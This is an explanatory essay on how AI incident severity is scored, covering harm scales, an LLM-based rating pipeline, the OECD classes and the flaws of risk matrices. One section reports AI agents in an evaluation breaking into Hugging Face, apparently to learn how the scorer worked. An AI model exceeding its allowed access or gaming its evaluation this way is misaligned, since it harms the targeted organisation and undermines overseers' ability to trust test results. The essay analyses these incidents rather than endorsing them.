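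Huge financial losses also cause poverty, illness and early death, but this doesn't justify a lower price, because the deaths belong in the physical category. If the financial anchors already allowed for them, a scorer who also recorded them as physical harm would count them twice. The MIT scale avoids some of this confusion by counting only "direct" financial loss. The HSL counts "dollar-equivalent damages", which could include harms other than lost money, so the two columns may not measure quite the same thing.

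The rates for converting between money and lives apply only where levels begin, so two harms at the same level can differ greatly even if the designers matched the boundaries perfectly. HSL level 3, for example, includes both a loss of $7 billion and an accident that kills 39,000 people. At the scale's usual rate, those deaths would equal a loss of about $390 billion.

### Whether the same level means equally bad

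Wisakanto and colleagues say they translated the numbers of deaths into "isolevels" for other harms. An isolevel works like a contour line on a map, which joins places at the same height. They claim that the anchors at a given level are about equally bad, whatever the kind of harm. At level 1, they match one death with $10 million of damage, 300 people out of work for a year or more, and the destruction of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest. This equates each person's unemployment with about $33,000 of damage and each acre of forest with $10,000.

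People will disagree with these prices, but they can see what to change. A critic who thinks $10,000 is too little for an acre of ancient forest can propose $50,000, which would change the anchor for level 1 to 200 acres. Other matches are harder to check. Level 4 includes Brexit, the Iraq War, "major power conflict in strategic region" and a rapid collapse of ice sheets that speeds up sea level rise. The appendix doesn't say how the designers decided that these were equally bad, so an assessor who disagreed would have no number to correct.

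Mylius, by contrast, writes of the MIT scale, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". The levels are meant to rank harms within one category. A privacy breach at level 4 is worse than one at level 3, but the scale doesn't establish whether it is worse than a physical harm at level 3. On this reading, the scale doesn't rank the payment failure against the pathogen.

This position is easier to defend, but it limits how the scores can be used, because an incident has a severity level for each category and no overall level. Suppose one incident scores 3 for physical harm and 2 for financial loss, and another scores 3 and 4. A reader can rank the second as worse without comparing injuries with money, because the physical scores are equal and its financial score is higher. If one incident scored 4 and 1 and the other 1 and 4, the reader would need a way to convert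 between injuries and money, which Mylius has deliberately not supplied.

People who use the scale often want an overall level anyway. In the expert survey, MIT FutureTech told participants to use the highest severity level if a risk could cause several types of harm. This makes sense only if level 5 for money is comparable to level 5 for deaths, an assumption Mylius declined to make.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify. This could matter a great deal at the catastrophic level, where losing $100 billion is a much lower bar than losing a million lives if a life is valued at anything near $10 million. Two experts who agreed completely about a risk could therefore give it very different chances of "catastrophe" if one thought about money and the other about deaths.

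A designer who wants a single level could make the exchange rate explicit and apply it throughout. With the HSL's rate of $10 million per death, the MIT financial bands would begin at $10 million for level 3, $1 billion for level 4 and $10 trillion for level 5. A loss of $120 billion would then be level 4, the same as the pathogen that killed 900,000 people. People could still dispute the rate, but it would at least be the same at every level. It would also need regular updating, because at 3% annual inflation the real value assigned to a life would halve in about 23 years.

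### Anchoring the loss of democratic rights

A loss of democratic rights is harder to score than a financial loss because it has no unit, and the people affected may not agree that it has happened. The winners of a disputed election may call it fair, and citizens of a dictatorship may not be free to call an election unfair.

The MIT scale uses descriptions for this category. Election interference is at level 2, "minor", where the financial anchor is a loss of $10,000 to $1 million. An authoritarian takeover is at level 4, where the financial anchor goes up to $10 billion. In a country of 50 million people, $10 billion is $200 per person, and few people would accept that in exchange for their democracy. Under Mylius's disclaimer, sharing a level doesn't mean that two harms are equally severe. But an analyst who takes the highest level across categories, or counts all the "level 4" incidents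 together, assumes that they are.

The descriptions also require scorers to use their own judgment. In the human and civil rights category, level 2 covers "significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands", and level 3 covers "major to widespread rights violations affecting thousands". Both levels involve thousands of people, so a scorer has to decide whether a restriction is "severe" or "major". Mylius reports that the language model's ratings differed from human ratings more often in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers.

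Better descriptions refer to things that an observer could check. The *Risk consequence guidance table* from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency has five levels, from "insignificant" to "severe". For the risk that a system makes public services less accessible, the lowest level covers brief inconvenience from technical faults that staff fix quickly and that keep nobody out. The next level covers limited, reversible problems in which some people have difficulty. A scorer can check whether anyone was shut out and whether the fault could be reversed, which is more helpful than the word "insignificant" alone.

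The same approach could work for elections. A low level might cover false information that officials correct before voting begins. A higher level might cover an election that a court annuls and orders rerun, and the level above that might cover a stolen election whose winner stays in office. A scorer could tell these apart without deciding whether the damage to democracy was "significant" or "major". Covert manipulation would still be difficult to score, because there might be no correction or court case to observe.

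The HSL has no column for democratic rights. The closest is "social disruption", which runs from large protests through riots and martial law to the collapse of civilisation. These anchors measure disorder, which a dictatorship may not cause. If an AI-assisted government abolished elections without deaths, riots or economic losses, the harm would score very low in every column.

Such harms can also be anchored by converting them into years of life, as with the earphone users' hearing loss, and then into deaths. If 10 million people lose free elections for four years, that is 40 million person-years. If each of those years is 1% worse than a year with free elections, the loss is equivalent to 400,000 years of life, or 10,000 deaths at 40 years of life per death. That is level 3 on the HSL and level 4 on the MIT scale.

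The 1% is only a guess, but its exact value matters less because the levels are wide. The loss would stay at level 3 on the HSL for any figure between 0.07% and 4%. On the MIT scale, it would stay at level 4, where the scale's own description places an authoritarian takeover, for any figure above 0.01%. Even a crude conversion can be enough to assign a level to a temporary loss of rights in one country.

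This method has serious weaknesses. It treats democracy as a benefit that each person enjoys separately, but much of democracy's value comes from what voters can do together, such as removing a government that starves or imprisons people. It also gives the same score to a country where everyone loses a tenth of their rights and one where a tenth of the people lose all of theirs. Some people would reject the conversion entirely because they think no number of deaths can measure the wrong of taking away someone's vote.

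The conversion is least reliable for authoritarian lock-in, where the result depends mostly on duration. If 8 billion people lived under a permanent dictatorship for a century, the loss would be equivalent to 200 million deaths under the same assumptions. That fits Saeri and colleagues' suggested comparison with a hundred million deaths. But a century is an arbitrary cut-off for something permanent. Over 300 years, with the same population, the loss would be equivalent to 600 million deaths, which would move it from level 5 to level 6 on the HSL.

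## How a reported incident is scored

Each entry in the AI Incident Database groups reports, mostly news articles, about one event. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to score the event in two steps, which Mylius described in April 2025.

### From news reports to severity levels

In the first step, the model summarises the incident, identifies the harms that the reports mention and sorts them into harm categories. It also classifies the incident by type of risk and by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. For the 2019 deepfake fraud against a British firm, the model should identify one harm, the loss of €220,000, and file the incident under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The cause was intentional human action using a system that was already available.

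In the second step, the model assigns a severity level to each harm in response to a separate request. This request contains only the structured list of harms, not the articles. The model should put the financial loss at level 2 of 5. All the other categories stay at level 1.

Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the articles had contributed to wrong ratings. For example, a columnist's claim that the fraud is the end of trust in the human voice might push the rating up, though it adds nothing about the size of the loss. But the second step can't rate a harm that the first step missed. If one article mentions in its last paragraph that the employee who made the payment had a breakdown, and the model leaves this out of its list, psychological harm stays at level 1. The tool stores a short justification for every decision, but a reviewer would have to go back to the articles to notice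 the omission.

The pipeline has changed since 2025. It first used the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model at the time. Arcola AI now builds and runs the pipeline, which also rates three harm categories that MIT has added. An earlier version of MIT's tracker also listed direct and indirect harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the team plans to replace the model then in use, Claude Sonnet 4, revise its instructions and reclassify the whole database. Using a model makes it practical to rescore every incident, which keeps them all on the same version of the scale. But charts made before and after the change may differ even if the incidents are the same.

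### How well the ratings match human ones

Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Some were much further off, partly because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. An error of even one point can be the difference between an injury and a death.

The pilot study in the June 2026 update found that human ratings are an imperfect standard too. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to rate ten incidents in ten harm categories, using the same instructions as the model and only the reports in the database. The reviewers first worked separately, then resolved their disagreements, and their consensus became the standard for judging eight models.

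The study measured agreement on severity with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It penalises a gap of two levels four times as heavily as a gap of one. The two reviewers' kappa was 0.31 before they conferred, which counts as "fair" under a common rule of thumb, two grades below "substantial".

Reviewers can agree on most ratings and still have a low kappa. Most incidents involve only a few kinds of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably level 1, and agreement on those adds little to kappa. Suppose both reviewers chose level 1 in 92 cases and level 3 in two. In the other six, one chose level 1 and the other level 3, with each reviewer giving the higher rating three times. They would agree on 94% of the ratings, but kappa would be about 0.37. They would also disagree on the ratings that matter most, since at least one reviewer saw substantial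 harm in eight cases and both saw it in only two of them.

Several models matched the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. MIT now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts. But the comparison favors the models, because both reviewers' mistakes lowered their agreement with each other, while their discussion had presumably removed some of those mistakes from the consensus. Comparing each model with each reviewer's first ratings would be fairer. The study also used only ten incidents and didn't cover the three added categories.

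The models also differed in consistency. Opus 4.6, one of the two strongest overall, gave the same classification in 94% of repeated runs on average. Haiku 4.5 averaged only 69%, although it was among the three models that most clearly beat the reviewers' score on severity. A second run of Haiku could easily give a different rating from the first.

Such errors don't cancel out across a large database, because an incident that belongs at level 1 can only be scored too high. Suppose 1,500 of the tracker's 1,600 incidents caused no financial loss, and the model wrongly put 5% of those at level 2. The chart would then show 75 false losses and at most 100 real ones. MIT advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to check them with further analysis. Checking a surprising trend would have to include reading the incidents behind it.

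### The OECD's classes for realised and potential harm

The tracker rates the harm that reports describe, so a near-fatal event may score no higher than one that posed no risk of death. Perset and Aranda's classification for the OECD covers both actual and potential harm.

| Class | Harm | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Realised | Harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
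| Serious AI incident | Realised | A death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | Realised | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |
| AI hazard | Potential | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
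| Serious AI hazard | Potential | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |

The three classes of realised harm are nested, so every disaster is also a serious incident. One death is enough to make an incident serious. Whether a serious incident is also a disaster depends on both the damage and the affected community's resources. An AI failure that cut off electricity to 50,000 people for a month might overwhelm a small island but not a large country, which could bring in engineers and generators from other regions. A scale based only on deaths or dollars could give the failure the same rating in both places.

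Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as "serious". The same loss of property might therefore be a serious incident in one country and an ordinary one in another. They also allow several small incidents to add up to a serious one.

There is no separate class for a potential disaster, so a fault that could kill one hospital patient and a fault that could cut off a country's food supply both count as serious hazards. An assessor who needs to distinguish them could assign a separate severity level to the potential harm.

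### Scoring the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

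On the MIT scale, physical harm is at level 1 unless somebody was hurt. Financial harm is at level 2 if the investigation and repairs cost between $10,000 and $1 million and the scorer counts them as a direct loss. A higher bill would take it to level 3. A contained breach of basic data is at level 1 for privacy, but a breach of identifiable data on a few thousand people would be at level 3. Level 2 or 3 is a reasonable provisional score for financial loss, while the privacy score stays open until the scorer knows what data the agents obtained and whose it was.

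Under the OECD's classes, the intrusion is at least an AI incident, because financial harm to an organisation counts as harm to property. Whether it is a serious incident depends on the size of the loss and the jurisdiction. It doesn't look like a disaster, since an intrusion into one company doesn't necessarily stop a community from functioning.

The incident was plausibly a serious hazard as well. Many organisations build on files from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered those files might have harmed a large number of them. If the losses would have exceeded $100 million, the potential harm would be at level 4 on the MIT scale even if the realised harm was at level 2, and an overall score of 3 would hide both levels.

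The number of agents doesn't directly affect either score. Severity depends on the damage, which a single agent could also have caused. The agents' conduct is relevant to why the intrusion happened and whether it could happen again, but it belongs in the record of causes.

### Combining several harms into one score

An official with fifty incidents to investigate may want one number for each, and the tracker gives 13. Three invented incidents show how much the result depends on the rule for combining them:

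- A hospital's AI system miscalculates a dose and one patient dies. Physical harm is at level 3 and everything else at level 1.
- A shop's AI agent leaks 500 customers' details, pays $20,000 to fraudsters and ruins $20,000 of stock. Three categories are at level 2 and the rest at level 1.
- A failure in an AI system at an insurer leads to one death, a loss of $50 million and a leak of 500,000 people's records. Three categories are at level 3 and the rest at level 1.

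The simplest rule scores an incident by its worst harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses this rule in one of the tracker's preset views, which sorts incidents by highest severity level. Another rule adds up the severity levels of all the harms, with or without a weight for each category. Singh proposes a compromise in *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification with Diminishing-Contribution Context Modeling*. The worst harm sets the base score, and the other harms add half their combined weight, up to a fixed cap.

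The last column of the table uses assumed values: 0 points for a harm at level 1, 10 at level 2 and 40 at level 3, with a cap of 20 points.

| Incident | Worst harm | Sum of 13 levels | Worst harm with capped additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from a wrong dose | 3 | 15 | 40 |
| Leak, fraud and ruined stock | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Death, large loss and large leak | 3 | 19 | 60 |

The sum ranks the shop's troubles above the patient's death. Giving physical harm extra weight can prevent this, but with 12 other categories that could each reach level 2, a death is sure to rank higher only if physical harm counts more than six times as much as any other category. A weight of seven, however, ranks a broken arm (26) above a financial loss of more than $100 billion (23) when neither incident involves any other harm.

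The error comes from adding ordinal levels, which is no safer than averaging them. Adding the harms themselves would be less misleading. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the shop's incident is as bad only if each customer's leaked details count as nearly $20,000 of harm. People can argue about whether that figure is right, which they can't do with a sum of 16.

Scoring each incident by its worst harm ranks the death above the shop's losses, but it gives the first and third incidents the same score. A scorer can break the tie by comparing the second-worst harms, then the third-worst, and so on. This requires no arithmetic and ranks the three incidents sensibly. But like the simpler rule, it assumes that level 3 is equally bad in every category, which Mylius doesn't claim for the MIT scale.

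Singh's rule also separates the first and third incidents. It prevents minor harms from outweighing a death as long as the cap is smaller than the gap between levels. With the points assumed here, the shop's score could not exceed 30, however many minor harms it caused. A drawback is that a sixth minor harm does not raise the score.

One of Singh's later adjustments multiplies the score according to how many people the incident affected or how far the damage spread, whichever factor is larger. This is sensible because the factors overlap, so using both would partly count the same thing twice. Another adjustment can only lower the score, depending on the quality of the evidence. Early reports of a grave incident are often poor, so this could rank the incident too low just when someone should look at it. Singh requires human review when confidence is low, but recording severity and confidence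 separately would be clearer.

### Ranking kinds of harm with AI Harmonics

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei and colleagues rank categories of harm instead of single incidents. They use 816 annotations that experts made in March and April 2024 for the AIAAIC repository, another public collection of AI incidents. Each annotation records a harm category and the groups the incident affected.

The severity ranking applies to the groups, whatever happened to them. Vei and colleagues put nine groups in an order that they call illustrative. Artists and content creators are at rank 1, businesses at 3, workers at 5, users at 6, vulnerable groups at 7, government at 8 and the general public at 9. For each harm category, they plot the cumulative share of harms against the rank of the group and take the area under the curve as an index. The calculation reduces to

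index = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) ÷ 9.

Political and economic harms have the highest index, 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Physical and psychological harms follow at 0.73. Autonomy harms (0.53) and financial and business harms (0.51) have the lowest indices. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent action.

Averaging the ranks treats them as evenly spaced, although the paper presents the index as free of assumptions about the distance between them. If all the harms in a category fell on vulnerable groups, its index would be 0.72. A category whose harms fell half on workers and half on the general public would also get 0.72, because their ranks, 5 and 9, average 7, the rank of vulnerable groups. The two categories are equally severe only if vulnerable groups belong exactly midway between workers and the public.

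The order of the groups matters even more. To test small disagreements about the order, Vei and colleagues swapped up to five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups, and the ranking of categories hardly changed. To test the effect of missing data, they randomly deleted 80% of the annotations, and the highest and lowest categories stayed in place. But when they allowed any order of the groups, the index for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Reversing the order Vei and colleagues chose would subtract every index from one, putting political and economic harms last and financial harms first.

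There is also no good reason to set a harm's severity by who suffers it. This ranking puts the death of an artist at the bottom and a mild nuisance to the general public at the top. Political harms rank as the most severe because they tend to fall on governments and the public.

Vei and colleagues say that the method can also use the MIT tracker's severity levels instead of groups. The ranks would then describe how bad each harm was, although the index would still be an average of ordinal numbers. A table of how many incidents in each category reached level 3, 4 or 5 would avoid that problem and be easier to read.

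### Why incident counts can mislead

Even perfect severity ratings wouldn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because they cover only the incidents that reach a database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count mixes three things: how much opportunity for harm there is (exposure), how often that opportunity leads to harm, and how many of the harms somebody reports. In simplified form,

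recorded incidents = exposure × harms per exposure × share of harms recorded.

Suppose use of a system triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and growing press interest raises the share of incidents that are recorded from 1% to 4%. Recorded incidents then rise sixfold, while total harm rises by only half.

A harm appears in a public database only after six steps. Somebody has to detect it, recognise the AI's part in it, make a lasting record and report it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and accept it as within scope. If half the harms that reached each step passed it, fewer than 2% would enter the database.

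Some harms are much more likely to be reported than others. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user may be in the news the same day, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never be, because no victim can afford to pursue the case. The AI Incident Database also partly reflects what a small group of people read. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

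This makes trends in reported incidents hard to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems for generating images, voices and video now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022. More people certainly make deepfakes now than in 2022, but deepfakes are also easy for journalists to recognise and illustrate. The share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period, but these failures may not have become rarer, because their share also falls when other kinds of incident grow faster.

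Editors must also decide what counts as one incident. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues give the example of the Dutch benefits scandal, which an editor could record as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. Its start and end dates are unclear either way. A popular chatbot can likewise make the same mistake with thousands of users, and the database's editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident.

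These choices greatly affected the results when Mengesha and colleagues studied chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they counted the harms within each entry instead, the total rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because two of the 2025 entries covered many cases. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news reports automatically, had 77 matches for 2025, but only three distinct cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

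They then estimated the scale of the problem from other sources, including OpenAI's figures on how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent and how often its models respond badly.

| US conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4 million | 12 million |
| With a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

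On these estimates, total harm rose by about two-thirds while each conversation became much safer. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" because exposure is growing but harm per exposure is not. After allowing for errors in the estimates, they put the probability of "mitigating" at only 58.6%. They gave 9.8% to "escalating", in which harm per exposure also grows, and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". The estimates also use ChatGPT's figures for every other chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may respond quite differently.

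The estimates weight every bad response equally, so a reply that failed to suggest a helpline counts as much as one that preceded a death. The worst responses could therefore have become more common while the overall rate fell. An analyst would need a separate rate for each severity level to check this, but the two databases contained only a handful of individual cases of suicide or self-harm in either year.

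## Combining severity with likelihood

Many assessors use a risk matrix to rank harms that have not happened. The matrix has severity levels along one side and likelihood levels along the other, and each cell contains a rating, often shown as a colour.

### From a scenario to a risk level

Wisakanto and colleagues use a risk matrix with the six severity levels of the HSL, nine likelihood levels and ratings from 0 to 9. The assessor goes through the AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, the assessor writes scenarios in which harm could follow.

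A scenario is a chain of steps. The assessor estimates how probable each step is if the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that a model could help someone sabotage a dam, a 2% chance that anyone would use it for this, and a 5% chance that the attempt would succeed. The scenario then has a probability of 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, which is likelihood level 5. If the flood would kill 50,000 people, its severity level is 4, and the scenario is at risk level 5 in the table below.

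| Likelihood level (lowest probability) | HSL 1: 1+ deaths | HSL 2: 20+ | HSL 3: 700+ | HSL 4: 40,000+ | HSL 5: 3.5 million+ | HSL 6: 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (1 in 10) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 (1 in 100) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 (1 in 1,000) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 (1 in 10,000) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 (1 in 100,000) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 (1 in 1 million) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
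| 2 (1 in 10 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 (1 in 100 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 (below 1 in a trillion) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Small errors in the probabilities of the steps also multiply. If all three probabilities in the dam example were twice as high, the scenario would be eight times as likely and move up to risk level 6. Tests can help estimate the probabilities of some steps. For example, if testers get past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely an attacker is to do the same, but not of how many attackers there are.

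The probability also depends on the period, which the assessor has to state. A 1 in 4,000 chance per year is about 1 in 800 over five years, which is one likelihood level higher. Two assessments that use different periods are not comparable until their probabilities are converted to the same period.

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate their likelihood levels with familiar events, but they assign several to the wrong level. Seven heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 128, but they use it to illustrate the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. They place three double sixes in a row (1 in 46,656) two levels too high, and they swap the levels for four of a kind and a straight flush in poker. An assessor who used these examples to judge small probabilities could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

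The table also has a gap near the bottom. Likelihood level 1 ends at 1 in 100 million and level 0 begins at 1 in a trillion, so a probability of 1 in a billion has no level. The gap is awkward because 1 in a billion per flight hour is the limit for catastrophic failures in the aviation standard that the paper presents as a model.

When several people assess a system, they first make their own estimates, then compare their reasons wherever the estimates differ widely. The framework uses the highest estimate that still stands after this discussion, because it is designed to err towards overstating risk.

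The summary for the whole system is also a maximum, the highest risk level of any scenario. This prevents mild scenarios from diluting a grave one, but it doesn't show how many grave ones there are. A system with thirty separate level 6 scenarios, each with 40 expected deaths, has 1,200 expected deaths in total, yet it would rank below a system with a single level 7 scenario and 70 expected deaths. Readers can see this only by checking a second table, which counts the scenarios in each cell.

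### Whether the risk levels track expected deaths

A scenario's expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. By this measure, the matrix sometimes ranks scenarios at the lower limits of its bands in the wrong order. For example, it assigns risk level 6 to a 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths (350 expected deaths) and the higher risk level of 7 to a 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths (70 expected deaths).

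Using the middle of each band makes this rank reversal worse. For bands this wide, the suitable middle is the geometric mean of the band's limits. The level 6 scenario then has about 13,000 expected deaths and the level 7 scenario about 1,700.

But such reversals are rare. Without likelihood level 0, the table has 48 cells, which form 1,029 pairs with different risk levels. If we calculate each cell's expected deaths from the lower limits of its severity and likelihood ranges, only six pairs are in the wrong order. If we use the geometric midpoints of the ranges instead, and take 8 billion deaths as the upper limit of the top severity level, 11 pairs are in the wrong order. Each risk level has roughly ten times as many expected deaths as the one below.

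Wisakanto and colleagues don't give a formula for the table or say that its levels should track expected deaths. But they say that users can derive expected losses from the framework, and they use expected value to argue that even very small probabilities of global catastrophe matter. These statements and the close fit make expected deaths a fair test. Giving extra weight to catastrophes would not justify the reversal in the example above, where the smaller disaster has the higher level.

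A bigger problem is the width of the cells. Each likelihood band spans a factor of 10, and each severity band spans a factor of 16 to 143, again using an upper end of 8 billion deaths. Expected deaths can therefore vary by a factor of 160 to 1,400 within one cell. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths is at level 6, as before. If the probability and the death toll were both slightly lower, the scenario would drop one band on each axis, to level 4, although it would still have almost 350 expected deaths.

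The table below gives the full range for each of the higher risk levels, again assuming that no disaster can kill more than 8 billion people.

| Risk level | Fewest expected deaths | Most expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 350,000 | 8 billion |
| 8 | 4,000 | 80 million |
| 7 | 70 | 5 million |
| 6 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 350 |

Two scenarios can therefore be three levels apart and still be ranked in the wrong order, since a level 4 scenario can have 350 expected deaths and a level 7 scenario only 70. If they are four or more levels apart, the higher one always has more expected deaths, provided that the assessor chose the right bands.

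### Cox's objections to risk matrices

The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices in general have problems of this kind. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) is a readable account of the argument, in which risk is probability multiplied by impact.

One objection is that the matrix has poor resolution, so it can't rank two risks with the same rating. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

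Risk matrices can also cause rank reversal, in which a smaller risk is rated above a larger one. If we plot probability against impact, risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher impact makes up for a lower probability. The cells' horizontal and vertical edges can't follow this curve, so wherever cells with different ratings meet, parts of the lower-rated cell contain larger risks than parts of the higher-rated one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) cites an example from Cox in which a matrix based on a US military safety standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

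A matrix can even do worse than chance. Suppose that probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and that a 2×2 matrix divides each at 0.5. Risks that are low on both are green, and risks that are high on only one are yellow. Now take a list on which the probability and impact of every risk add up to 0.75:

- A risk with a probability of 0.40 and an impact of 0.35 is green. Their product is 0.14.
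- A risk with a probability of 0.65 and an impact of 0.10 is yellow. Their product is 0.065.

Every yellow risk on this list is smaller than every green one, so the matrix ranks all these pairs wrongly, while random guessing would get about half of them right. This happens because probability falls as impact rises. Eight to Late notes that such lists are common, since many situations combine frequent small losses with rare large ones. AI risks often follow this pattern, ranging from everyday fraud to catastrophes that may never happen.

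Cox then asked what a matrix needs in order to be useful at all. The minimum condition, "weak consistency", is that every risk in the top category (red) is larger than every risk in the bottom one (green). It has three consequences:

- A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because the curve of equal risk through their common edge would leave some larger risks on the green side.
- No red cell can be in the bottom row or the left column. Those cells include probabilities or impacts close to zero, so they contain some tiny risks.
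- The matrix needs at least three colours.

Cox added two more conditions. A risk whose probability and impact both increase gradually shouldn't go from green to red without passing through another colour, and risks of equal size should get the same colour as far as the grid permits. Together, the three conditions leave only one way to colour a 3×3 matrix with three colours: the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the other three are yellow. A 4×4 matrix also has only one valid colouring, with four red cells in the top right corner. Most organisations choose their colours by intuition, so they are unlikely to arrive at these patterns.

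### Scores, boundaries and colours

The designers of a matrix also make arbitrary choices that change the ranking. For their 2013 paper *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (summarised in JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 oil and gas papers that recommend and demonstrate risk matrices. Twenty-five gave worse risks higher scores, and five gave them lower scores.

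The direction of the scale, meaning whether high or low scores are worse, can decide which risk ranks first. Suppose high scores are worse, and risk A scores 5 out of 5 for probability and 1 for impact, while risk B scores 2 and 3. B ranks as worse, with a product of 6 against A's 5. If the scale is reversed so that low scores are worse, A scores 1 and 5, and B scores 4 and 3. The products are now 5 for A and 12 for B, so A ranks as worse. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that Bratvold showed the same effect in a drilling example, where "severe losses" took priority over blowout prevention until he reversed the scale.

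According to Wolters Kluwer, an example matrix from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority appears to multiply ordinal scores, so that a risk rated "remote" and "hazardous" seems twice as large as one rated "improbable" and "major". The HSL matrix avoids this problem because assessors look up the risk level instead of multiplying level numbers.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that a small change in where the categories begin could greatly change which risks came first, and the HSL has this problem too. On the HSL, a 1 in 50,000 chance of 100 million deaths, or 2,000 expected deaths, ranks at level 6. A 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths ranks higher, at level 7, although it has only 200 expected deaths. If the designers had started the HSL one place earlier in the Fibonacci sequence, 100 million deaths would be at severity level 6 instead of 5, and the two risks would tie at level 7.

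The same survey found that most of the papers contained inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. JPT also gives an example of a matrix whose top category is open-ended, so a $20 million loss gets the same score as a $50 billion one.

### How people read a matrix

Even a well-designed matrix is useful only if people can read it. In a study by the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, members of the public judged which of two risks was numerically worse. Those who used a typical colour-coded matrix got 7 of 18 comparisons right. If each comparison had two possible answers, guessing would have produced about nine correct answers. The result depends on which pairs the researchers chose, since difficult pairs would produce a low score for almost any matrix. It still counts against supporters' claims that matrices are clear.

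The Winton Centre also found that colours biased decisions. People preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The researchers tried an alternative design in which a cell could contain more than one colour.

This bias could easily affect spending on AI safeguards. Suppose a developer can afford one of two safeguards, each against a different scenario that would kill 100,000 people:

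| Safeguard | Chance before | Chance after | Risk level | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 95 | 1 in 105 | Falls from 7 to 6 | About 100 |
| B | 1 in 11 | 1 in 99 | Stays at 7 | About 8,100 |

A manager whose target is to reduce the number of level 7 risks would buy safeguard A, although B prevents about 80 times as many expected deaths. The developer could avoid this by listing each risk's estimated probability and deaths next to its level.

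### What a matrix can still do

People who defend risk matrices mostly value the discussion they prompt. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, focuses attention on the highest risks and prompts discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a later article, he objects that critics often study poorly defined matrices without the information that goes into them. He compares this to measuring a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't show how people use the drug.

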